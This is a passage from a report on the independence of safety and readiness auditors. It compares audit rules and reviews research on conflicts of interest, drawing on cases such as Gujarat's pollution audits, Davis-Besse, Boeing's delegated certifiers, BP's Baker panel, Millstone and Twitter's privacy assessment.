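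The company still keeps considerable control. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the company chooses the auditor and checks whether it is independent. The auditor designs its own methods but bases its criteria on the company's benchmarks for compliance. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditor has doubts about, the verdict is "positive with comments". The company also publishes the report and may remove confidential or sensitive passages, but it must send regulators the full version and explain the cuts.

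The ban on contingent fees would not have prevented the pressure that prosecutors alleged at Brumadinho, because a company can pay a fixed fee for this year's audit and still make next year's contract depend on the result. The Act forbids companies from unduly influencing an audit, but Article 37 does not specifically forbid them from replacing an auditor who gave a negative opinion.

| Threat | NRC criteria, 1982 | GAO standards, 2024 | EU Article 37, 2022 |
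|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Asks about shares, but the company hires the reviewer | Warns against undue dependence, with no percentage | Bans contingent fees, but the company pays |
| Future work or a job | Leaves this open | Covers job negotiations | Limits related services for a year, but not jobs or repeat audits |
| Own earlier advice | Bars direct involvement and weighs similar work | Requires safeguards or withdrawal | Bars related services in the previous year only |
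| Familiarity | Asks about past employment and relatives | Covers family and long association, with no time limit | Limits the firm to ten consecutive years, with no specific rule on personal ties |
| Pressure | Has only a general demand for objectivity | Covers threats to replace the auditor | Bans undue influence in general terms |
| Access | Leaves this open | Lists legal rights of access as a protection for government auditors | Gives a right of access |
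| Scope or publication | Records comments on drafts, but leaves scope to the NRC's order | Covers interference with both | Fixes the scope by law, but lets the company redact |

### Four hard cases

A reviewer who works unpaid but needs an invitation to return would pass all five of the NRC's checks. But if her research depends on seeing the firm's staff and data again next year, the firm can still punish her for criticism by not inviting her back. Outside evaluators of AI models can be in this position, and the AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard for them, AEF-1. A contract that guarantees several reviews in advance, or a regulator with power over access, would largely solve the problem. A promise to always invite her back would not, because nobody can test it until she has written something the firm dislikes.

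A charity may take no money from the firm it audits but depend on donors who have invested in that firm. The NRC's criteria would miss this tie because they covered the reviewers' own shareholdings. GAO's category of undue influence from outside the audit organisation could cover it. The threat to independence is serious if a donor provides 60 per cent of the budget and can stop paying at any time, but slight if the donor made one small gift years ago. Some investors would welcome a severe audit because an accident could ruin them, but they might prefer to read it in private. The charity should publish each donor's name, share of its income and stake in the firm. Disclosure helps readers judge the conflict but does not remove it. Under the Digital Services Act, academics who want access to platforms' data must not only disclose their funding but also be independent of commercial interests.

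A former employee's independence depends on what job they held and how recently they left. Someone who left the payroll department ten years ago has little reason to protect the emergency team, but someone who led that team until last spring would be judging their own decisions. Skjei thought past employment at PG&E was probably irrelevant except for people who had been managers there within ten years. Checking only for past employment at PG&E would also have been too narrow. In October 1982, Teledyne told the NRC that it would keep on the review two former employees of Bechtel, an engineering company that was then helping PG&E verify the plant's design. Former employees often know where the weak points are, so an audit leader can interview them or take their advice without giving them control of the findings.

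Where a field seems to have only one competent reviewer, and that reviewer has a conflict, GAO's rule could mean no audit. A flawed review may be better than none if readers know about the conflict and can allow for it. It is worse than none if it reassures people without good reason or stops them looking for another reviewer. Someone outside the firm should first check whether another competent reviewer exists, because a firm that likes its reviewer has a motive to claim there is no alternative. If there is no one else, the conflicted reviewer can gather and explain the evidence while a person without ties sets the questions and writes the conclusions. The result should be called an expert assessment with a stated conflict, not an independent audit.

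### Whether expertise and independence trade off

Simpson warned Palladino that the Diablo Canyon criteria might set a precedent for the whole industry, and wanted the criteria to leave enough qualified experts to do the work. His concern reflects a common argument that only people who have worked closely with a dangerous technology understand it well enough to judge it. Because few organisations use the technology, the argument goes, anyone with this expertise is bound to have ties to them, and those ties make reviewers less likely to find or report faults. If all of this is true, stricter rules on independence always make reviewers less competent.

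How much close experience an auditor needs depends on the question. Checking the seismic design of a reactor takes rare skills, and even checking the written test for guards at Oak Ridge took a specialist. But an auditor needs much less specialist knowledge to find that a rota has no deputy at weekends or, as at British Energy, that a company has not justified further cuts. A readiness audit usually involves both kinds of question, so only part of the team needs deep expertise.

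Diablo Canyon supports the claim that experts in a small field have ties. Besides their years at Teledyne, Cooper and Cloud had both served on an engineering standards sub-committee. At the time of the review, its chairman was one of Cloud's subcontractors. These were mostly ties to other experts, which matter less than a contract with the company under review. Ties to the company are also avoidable, since an engineer can spend a career in nuclear power without working for PG&E.

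Some reviewers with ties have been harshly critical, including McDonald's shuttle team and James Card, who criticised the Coast Guard programme he had once helped to run. A few frank reports cannot show that ties are harmless, and studies that measure how payment affects auditors are better evidence. But the examples suggest that some ties bias reviewers less than others. A retired admiral who is no longer seeking promotion has less to lose by being frank than a company whose contract is up for renewal.

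The weakest part of the argument is the claim that expertise always comes with ties. The EU's rules let several organisations share an audit. Each must be independent, but they need the required expertise only as a group, so an algorithm specialist can work with a firm that knows how to audit. Regulators can also build their own expertise. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC's staff began separate seismic analyses as benchmarks for the work of PG&E and its reviewers. Both approaches take money and time, so a regulator that needs an answer within weeks may face a trade-off between expertise and independence. Over several years, steady demand for audits could let more engineers make a living from reviewing alone.

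Even in the short term, not every threat to independence involves a trade-off with expertise. Experience in a field brings familiarity and earlier work with it, but reviewers gain no expertise from a fee that depends on the verdict or from a client's power to delete findings. A regulator can therefore ban both without losing experts.

Comments on drafts are a partial exception, because the firm may know something the reviewer has missed. Cloud's draft said that no design information had gone to equipment suppliers, which looked damaging. A PG&E employee objected, explaining that PG&E had tested the relevant pump itself and so had nothing to send. With a published record of comments and changes, Cloud could have corrected the passage and everyone else could have seen who asked for the correction.

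## What studies show conflicts do to audit findings

Cases such as Brumadinho show that a conflict of interest can distort an audit, but not how often or by how much. To measure that, researchers need many audits and a way to check what the auditors should have reported. They had both in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a second team could repeat the auditors' pollution measurements.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

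Since 1996 Gujarat's more heavily polluting plants have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler chimney, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

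*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that these rules achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

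Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat at random into two groups of similar size. One group kept the existing system. The other had new rules for its 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
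- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 56 per cent were. The gap was widest for smoke particles, where the auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit and the colleges found 59 per cent. Most of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

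Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Suspiciously many particle readings still fell just below the limit, so some false reporting continued. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in emissions. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish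 from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

### Why nobody knows which change did the work

Every plant in the reformed group received all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment, re-checks and accuracy bonuses. Testing each change alone would have needed more plants. Some of the changes might also have failed alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks could keep the money and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would win business despite the re-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not have afforded to do the work.

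When the accuracy bonuses began at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the comparison group. Auditors at plants under the old system also reported more accurately if a college had recently re-checked one of their other clients. Both patterns suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, but neither comparison was randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could explain them.

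The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to the full package, and anyone who adopts only part of it should expect a smaller effect. Proposals to pay evaluators of AI models from a pooled fund, for example, include only one of the four changes. Auditing in Gujarat was also very poor before the reform. Where auditors already visit the site and do the work, there is less false reporting to remove.

Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random since 2015, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, also require random selection but leave fees and payment to later guidelines (*Corporate Affairs Bulletin*, 2025). According to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students published by Law and Other Things, a government officer's findings override an auditor's under the rules, and nobody has to publish the audit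 reports. The override could catch a dishonest auditor, but an official could also use it to suppress an honest report.

### Factory audits, repeat visits and payment

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, adjusting for differences such as team size and the factory's number of previous audits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

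| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 4 per cent fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid | 8 per cent fewer than when the buyer paid |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained auditor | About 2 per cent more |
| All-female team | 6 per cent more than an all-male team |
| Mixed team | 7 per cent more than an all-male team |
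| Longer service by the longest-serving auditor | More, but by less with each added year |
| No advance notice | No clear difference |

The auditing company chose its teams mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that lenient auditors went to better factories. But nobody re-inspected the factories, so a longer list of violations may mean that the auditors were more thorough, or that they recorded trivial faults others would have let pass. The result on gender may depend on the setting, because most workers in these industries are women and may talk more freely to other women. For readiness audits, this suggests choosing auditors whom staff will talk to, including staff on the night shift.

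The effect of payment looks small compared with the results from Gujarat, possibly because buyers usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A supplier that paid therefore probably had less power over the auditor than a Gujarati plant did. This would fit the idea that choosing the auditor matters more than paying the fee, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

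Credit ratings, like readiness audits, are judgements about a possible future failure. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

### Competition among vehicle inspectors

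In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage cannot attract customers by charging less, but it can attract them by testing more leniently. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

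Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the area and the cars' age, model and mileage. Only about 7 per cent of cars failed, so with each additional rival, a garage passed roughly one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed.

The researchers found the pattern of higher pass rates only at garages open to the public, not at those that tested only their owner's fleet and had no customers to lose. The effect was stronger for older cars, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and for garages that had recently opened. Higher pass rates do not prove fraud, and the researchers could not re-test the cars. Inspectors mostly earned an hourly wage, and earlier research found that those who changed jobs tended to adopt the pass rate of their new garage. Hiring an honest inspector may therefore do little if the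 business depends on lenient results.

Results that cluster just inside a limit are another warning sign. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports a sharp break in emissions results at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A reviewer of emergency teams could look for the same pattern, such as dozens of drills in which staff called the authorities after exactly 14 minutes when the limit was 15. Honest teams may also aim just inside a limit, so the reviewer would have to compare the team's log with an independent record, such as the telephone company's.

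Competition can reward accuracy rather than leniency. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which advisers helped clients judge the value of jars of coins. Competition for clients reduced the need for disclosure rules. Those clients wanted accurate advice, whereas drivers wanted a pass. Competition pushes reviewers towards whatever the person choosing them values, so it would probably improve readiness audits if a worried regulator chose the reviewer and weaken them if the audited firm did.

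### Bias that auditors do not notice

Some of the auditors in Gujarat must have known that they were inventing numbers, but a reviewer who wants to be honest can also reach a biased verdict. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's judgements shifted when they had a tie to someone with a stake in the answer. Their public statements and private assessments shifted by similar amounts, even though they had clear incentives to be objective in private. If they had been lying to please their side, their private assessments should have been more accurate, so they seem to have believed what they said.

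Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts have compromised them, a theory they called "moral seduction". If they are right, a reviewer's sincere statement that a client did not influence the findings is weak evidence, and threats to punish lying will not correct the bias.

Auditors in Gujarat did respond to checks and bonuses, but a false chemical reading is usually deliberate or the result of not taking a sample, and an auditor can stop doing either. It is harder for reviewers to correct a generous view of whether a tired crew would cope with an unfamiliar accident, because they may not know it is generous. However, the laboratory participants were making unfamiliar judgements in an artificial setting, and training or a sceptical colleague might help professional auditors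 do better.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the most common remedy for a conflict because it costs little and does not require anyone to give up a contract. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested it by having people estimate the value of something, such as a jar of coins, with advice from someone who knew more about it but earned more if the estimate was too high. When advisers had to disclose this conflict, they inflated their advice more, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

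Suppose a jar holds $10 and an adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest says it holds $12. After disclosing the conflict, the adviser says $15, and the listener cautiously subtracts $2 and guesses $13. That guess is further from the truth than the adviser's original $12.

The researchers suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate more because they feel freer to do so once they have warned the listener, or because they expect the listener to discount what they say. The three researchers tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In later experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can also make people feel obliged to follow biased advice, because ignoring it would show that they distrusted the adviser. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private.

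Other experiments found that disclosure helped. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners learned how good earlier advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found a benefit when listeners could punish bad advisers, and Sah found one where professional norms put the client first. These experiments suggest that the original result depends on the circumstances. They do not show that it was a fluke, because they did not repeat the original experiment exactly.

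Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that the experiments favourable to disclosure made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers the true value within a narrow range, and many gave advice outside it, so listeners could often see afterwards that an adviser had lied. Cain helped run the original experiments and has a reason to defend them, but the designs do differ. Deck and Tracy found that compulsory disclosure could still make bias worse when advisers had reputations to protect.

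Disclosing a reviewer's conflicts is unlikely to help readers of a readiness audit much by itself, because they rarely learn whether the last verdict was right. The emergency it concerned probably never happened. But a regulator is less likely than a patient to worry about offending an expert, and can demand the evidence or order a second review. Disclosure is therefore more useful if it leads to a decision, such as replacing the reviewer or re-checking the findings, than if it only appears in a footnote.

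### Whether reputation and familiarity can help

Auditors may also have reasons to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so a few plants must have valued a truthful report. But auditors in the same market still reported many illegal readings as legal, so reputation was not enough to keep them honest.

The evidence on familiarity is more mixed. Managers at several auditing firms told Short and colleagues that returning auditors could finish faster because they knew the factory and its staff. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor who needs a long time to learn a client's affairs should perhaps stay for more than a year. This applies to readiness audits, because an auditor who knows a control room will notice when an alarm panel has moved or an experienced supervisor has left.

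Auditing experience and familiarity with a particular client seem to affect findings differently. In the factory study, auditors with more years in the job recorded more violations, while teams with someone who had visited before recorded fewer. The study counted a team as familiar if even one member had been there before, so it does not show whether pairing a returning auditor with a new one would avoid the lower count. It also tracked individual auditors, so it does not show whether changing audit firms helps if the same people inspect the site.

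### How far the results apply to readiness

In Gujarat, a college could check an auditor's numbers by sampling the same chimney a week or two later. An emergency team's readiness can't be checked the same way, because no instrument measures it and the team may lose members within a week. But a second reviewer can re-check many of the facts behind a verdict, such as whether a certificate is valid, how many specialists are on the roster, or how quickly staff answer a call at 3 a.m. A separate panel can also score a recording of an exercise without seeing the first reviewer's marks.

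Re-checking a random sample is more likely to catch widespread misreporting than a single false entry. Suppose a second reviewer re-checks eight of an auditor's 40 items, the same one-in-five share as in Gujarat. The re-check has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one misreported item if there are ten, but only a 20 per cent chance if there is one. One wrong reading rarely changes the estimate of a region's pollution, but one missing specialist could leave an emergency team unable to act. The second reviewer should therefore re-check every item on which the team's task depends and sample only the rest.

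The overall judgement is harder to test because two panels that agree may share the same blind spot, especially if both come from the same small profession. Conflicts probably bias readiness verdicts towards what the paying client wants, as they do pollution reports, but the pollution studies don't show how large the effect is for readiness. It could be larger because vague criteria leave more room for generosity, or smaller because a reviewer who imagines the disaster may take more care than one filling in a pollution form.

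Bonuses for accuracy would be difficult to copy in readiness audits. The commissioning organisation could reward reviewers for matching the re-checks, but reviewers might then concentrate on certificates and rosters and neglect whether the crew can think under pressure. Paying them for each fault they find would encourage long lists of trivial faults.

The drop in pollution also depended on what happened after the audit. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face the regulator's harshest penalties, such as losing their electricity supply. If a readiness report goes only to the managers who ordered the staff cuts, better incentives for the reviewer could make the report more accurate without leading those managers to add staff.

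## Audit arrangements in which the reviewer is tied to the firm

In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully once the plants they inspected could no longer choose or pay them. Many reviewers of safety work lack that protection. They may come from another company in the same industry, receive a salary or fee from the firm, or share a site with its staff for years. Their reviews can still be useful, but how much to trust them depends on which parts of the audit the firm controls.

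### Seven questions for five arrangements

Peer reviewers belong to the industry they review. Under delegation, some of a company's own employees approve work on the regulator's behalf. A firm may also commission a panel of outsiders, or hire a reviewer on a regulator's orders. Resident inspectors work for the regulator but have their offices at the plant.

| Question | Peer review (US nuclear industry) | Delegation (Boeing) | Commissioned panel (BP) | Reviewer hired under an order (Millstone, Twitter) | Resident inspectors (NRC) |
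|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The industry's institute | Boeing, under the regulator's procedures | BP, after a federal board specified the expertise | The firm proposes and the regulator approves | The regulator |
| Who pays? | The operators | Boeing | BP | The firm | The regulator, mostly from industry fees |
| Who sets the scope? | The institute | The regulator | Mainly the federal board | The regulator's order | The regulator |
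| Who controls access? | The plant, as a member of the institute | Boeing | BP | The firm, within the terms of the order | The regulator, by law |
| Who can change the findings? | The institute | The regulator's managers can overrule them | The panel | The reviewer | The regulator |
| Who receives the report? | Operators, with access for the regulator | Boeing and the regulator | BP and the public | The firm and the regulator | The plant and the public |
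| Who can compel action? | Nobody by law | The regulator | BP's board | The regulator | The regulator |

The firm or its industry bears most of the cost in every column, so who pays matters less than whether the payer can stop paying. A plant owner that dislikes a consultant's report can let the contract lapse, but it must keep paying the NRC's fees even if it dislikes an inspector's report.

### Peer review and the hole at Davis-Besse

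American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), its authority comes from the industry, and its confidential incident reports encourage operators to police themselves and so avoid tighter federal rules. INPO also evaluates and grades each plant, and shares the grades with the industry's executives but not with the public. The industry's mutual insurer has considered these grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade can embarrass an operator and raise its premiums.

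Confidentiality encourages plant staff to admit mistakes to people who understand them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO was too lenient. The link to insurance gives managers a reason to act on a poor grade, but also a reason to make the plant look better than it is during the visit, much as promotion gave the missile officers at Malmstrom a reason to cheat.

INPO also has a non-financial tie to the plants it reviews. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, it directs the academy that coordinates training for all American nuclear operators. An INPO team that found a plant's crew badly trained could therefore be criticising INPO's own programme.

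The regulator is supposed to supply the independence that peer reviewers lack. GAO (1991) found that the NRC could see INPO's evaluations, and found no evidence that the NRC used them in place of its own inspections. In some cases, however, the NRC had not issued a notice about a safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. This avoided duplication, but it left people outside the industry without a warning they could have read.

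On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered by chance a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC task force's report, gives the cavity's area as 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 square centimetres). It went through almost 17 centimetres of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner, not designed for the purpose, was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water.

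There had been plenty of signs of the damage. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water, had built up on the vessel head and air cooler fins, and boric acid and particles of corroded metal had clogged filters. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports the task force's conclusion that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the plant and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience properly.

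After the discovery, INPO told operators frankly that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned of this in November 2002 only because somebody leaked the report to The New York Times.

The Davis-Besse case shows the limits of a peer's judgement. An experienced engineer from another plant can credibly say whether Davis-Besse does its work as well as the best of its competitors. But if the whole industry has grown used to a certain kind of leak, that engineer may well have too. The case does not support replacing peer review with regulation, because the regulator also missed the damage.

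Afterwards the NRC examined 20 third-party assessments of Davis-Besse and carried out its own inspections, rather than relying on any one reviewer. According to the NRC, it was not satisfied with the owner's organisational changes until 2009. INPO still has a semi-official role. It wrote part of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the government submitted for an international safety review in 2026. The NRC identifies INPO as the source of that part, so readers can tell the industry's account from the regulator's.

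### Boeing's employees who certify for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to manufacturers. More than 1,000 people at Boeing inspect parts, approve designs, witness tests or do related administration for the FAA. While doing this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing pays their salaries.

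After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of this system. FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* describes how the panel worked between March 2023 and February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven staff surveys by the company and its unions. They also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with FAA employees and Boeing staff, from the company's production line to its board.

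The FAA selected the panel's members, who included the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing. All of them signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing that kept the company's proprietary information out of the report and barred members from using assistants. Boeing also arranged the interviews, and some interviewees said that company lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

Boeing had already tried to protect its certifiers by separating their management from the design engineers and business units in 2021 and giving them an ombudsperson in 2022. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had made retaliation harder but had not ruled it out, particularly through pay and the ranking that decides who is furloughed. Some certifiers said their managers had treated them differently, or moved them to other work, after they raised concerns. Some engineers still answered to their old supervisors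 in practice.

Boeing audits the work of its certifying engineers every year, and the supervisor who controls each engineer's pay and career takes part in the assessment. This creates a conflict of interest in the audit itself, because an engineer who has just refused to approve a design may get a performance review from someone who wanted it approved.

Pressure also came from the government. FAA employees described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the Boeing certifier, without consulting either. In other cases, FAA staff asked certifiers to report on suppliers and other matters outside their delegated duties. Such requests could make certifiers inform on colleagues without clear authority to do so.

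The panel did not report how many interviewees had experienced retaliation, so its evidence shows that retaliation was a real risk but not how common it was. The lawyers' briefings may have made people more guarded. Some may also have mistaken an ordinary reassignment for a punishment. Boeing could have helped settle this by measuring whether its reforms worked, but it gave the panel no such measurements when asked.

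A Boeing certifier's finding that a part or test meets a rule is credible because the FAA can check the same documents. The certifier is much less well placed to judge whether the certification unit itself is ready for its work. The panel judged that the unit had enough people but that its experience was declining, because senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic. The remaining experts had less time to train others because they had to do more of the certifying themselves. An employee would need some courage to tell the regulator that the loss of experience was a reason to slow production.

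The most direct safeguard would be to take decisions on certifiers' pay and furlough away from anyone whose project the certifiers can delay. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider a milder step, keeping staff from outside the certification unit off the yearly audits. It also wanted FAA managers to consult their own oversight team before deciding a dispute. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing, and said it was tracking each one. The Navy's slow response to GAO shows that agreement does not ensure prompt action.

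### The panel that BP paid for

Five months after the 2005 explosion at Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety at its American refineries. The CSB could not force BP to agree, but it specified the subjects the panel should cover and asked BP to give the panel money, authority and full access to records and employees.

BP agreed and appointed an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included Nancy Leveson, an expert on the safety of complex systems, and Frank "Skip" Bowman, a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. The panel published its report in January 2007 (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

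According to Rodriguez (2011), the panel interviewed people, visited the refineries, surveyed staff and reviewed documents. It concentrated on process safety, which DuPont's survey at La Porte left out.

The panel also used technical specialists. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* (2007) calls the findings of ABS Consulting, a Houston firm, the "backbone" of the panel's report. Surveys and technical checks can each detect problems that the other misses. A survey can reveal that operators are afraid to report a faulty valve, but an engineer has to establish that the valve is faulty. If both methods find problems at the same refinery, a reader has less reason to attribute the findings to disgruntled staff or a fussy consultant.

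According to the CSB's report on the explosion, the panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five refineries and made ten recommendations. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* calls the panel's work thorough, independent and credible. Merritt was not a neutral judge, since her agency had proposed the panel, but the CSB had no reason to be lenient with BP.

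BP's funding of the review seems to have done little harm, for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. An outside body had defined the scope, and a panel set up for a single review had less to gain from pleasing BP than a consultancy hoping for repeat business. BP also knew that the report would be widely read. After Texas City, few people would have believed a flattering verdict, so the company had something to gain from a harsh one. A firm that commissions a panel before anything has gone wrong is under much less pressure to accept bad news.

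The panel's findings were authoritative only for five refineries at one point in time. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Offshore drilling had been outside the panel's scope, so the disaster does not refute its findings, but it was a mistake to treat the refinery review as a check on the whole company.

The Baker panel wanted BP's board to monitor progress closely. BP then appointed a panel member, L. Duane Wilson, as an independent expert to follow the work for five years and report to the board. He already knew the refineries and the evidence, which saved time. But he was measuring progress against recommendations he had helped to write, so he was better placed to judge whether BP had carried them out than whether they were right. Neither he nor the panel could shut a unit down, and if BP had ignored him,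 he could only have complained to the board that appointed him.

### The overseers at Millstone

The NRC can close that gap because it can keep a reactor shut down. In 1996 it issued two orders that the owner of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had to act on before restarting any of the plant's three reactors. According to the NRC, the August order required a third party to check that the company had found and corrected its design problems. The October order was about employees who raised safety concerns.

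NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) explains why the regulator no longer trusted the company to reform itself. Internal reviews since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers failed to solve known problems and tended to punish the people who reported them. Workers had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which suggested that the company's own system for handling concerns was not working.

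The October order divided control of the review:

- The company had 30 days to propose an overseer, and the NRC had to approve it.
- The overseer wrote its own plan, which the NRC also had to approve after the public had a chance to comment.
- Its staff could go anywhere on the site once they had met the NRC's entry requirements.
- It reported at least quarterly to the NRC and the company at the same time.
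- The company had to respond to every recommendation.
- Oversight would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC.

Simultaneous reporting removed the opportunity for the private editing that had caused trouble at Diablo Canyon. But the test of independence was fairly narrow. It ruled out anyone who had been directly involved in the activities under review, but did not mention shareholdings, relatives or hopes of future work.

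The order also required the overseer to encourage workers who brought it a safety concern to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If they would do neither, the overseer passed the concern to the NRC and limited who else could learn their names. The company therefore could not use its contract with the overseer to keep an allegation from the regulator.

The owner proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved. From May 1997, the consultants, the NRC and the company discussed progress at about a dozen public meetings near the plant, according to the NRC. In May 1998, the commission accepted that the improvements supported restarting Unit 3, on the condition that Little Harbor continue its oversight (NRC, 1999).

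An open-ended contract creates an unusual conflict, because the overseer earns fees for as long as it keeps finding problems. But it may also want work from other nuclear operators, who would not welcome a reviewer known for severity. The NRC limited both risks by deciding for itself when to lift the order, and it based that decision, in March 1999, on its own monitoring as well as the consultants' (NRC 1999). Little Harbor went on auditing afterwards, while NRC staff inspected the same area separately and reviewed the consultants' evaluations. At one later meeting, the NRC had Little Harbor present its results before the leader of the government's inspection team did.

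Little Harbor was well placed to judge whether Millstone's managers treated worried employees better than before, because it could watch them for months and survey the staff. It was much less able to judge whether the reactors were sound, which the August order covered. The arrangement's main failing was its timing, since the NRC acted five years after the company's reviewers had described the problem. A shutdown of three reactors then gave the owner a financial reason to cooperate that few firms under audit will have.

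### Twitter's assessor resigns

A similar arrangement failed at Twitter, now X. In May 2022 the company agreed to pay $150 million after the government accused it of using contact details collected for security to target advertisements. It also accepted an order from the consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to run a privacy and security programme and have an outsider assess the programme.

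The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) describes the terms of the assessment. The assessor had to judge whether the programme was in place and effective, identify gaps, follow up on earlier ones, and explain why its evidence was sufficient. It also had to certify that it had not relied primarily on what managers told it. Twitter hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) as the assessor that July.

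Elon Musk bought the company in October. Within two weeks, the chiefs of privacy, information security and compliance had all resigned. The company made at least five rounds of cuts after the purchase, which the government said had affected the team responsible for security, risk and compliance.

EY had planned to start work on site in January 2023, but in December the company said it did not have the people to support an audit. EY asked again at least weekly, and in February the company offered a start date of 15 March, which EY thought left too little time to test everything the order covered. David Roque, the EY partner in charge, testified that the departures "just left holes operationally". Many security controls no longer had a clear owner, and EY doubted that any executive could vouch for the programme. EY resigned without completing the assessment.

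The resignation is limited evidence about readiness. A security team that goes three months without sparing anyone to answer an auditor's questions has little slack for an emergency. But the team might still have kept hackers out by putting security work ahead of paperwork. EY never tested the controls, so it could report that it was unable to judge the programme, but not that the programme had failed.

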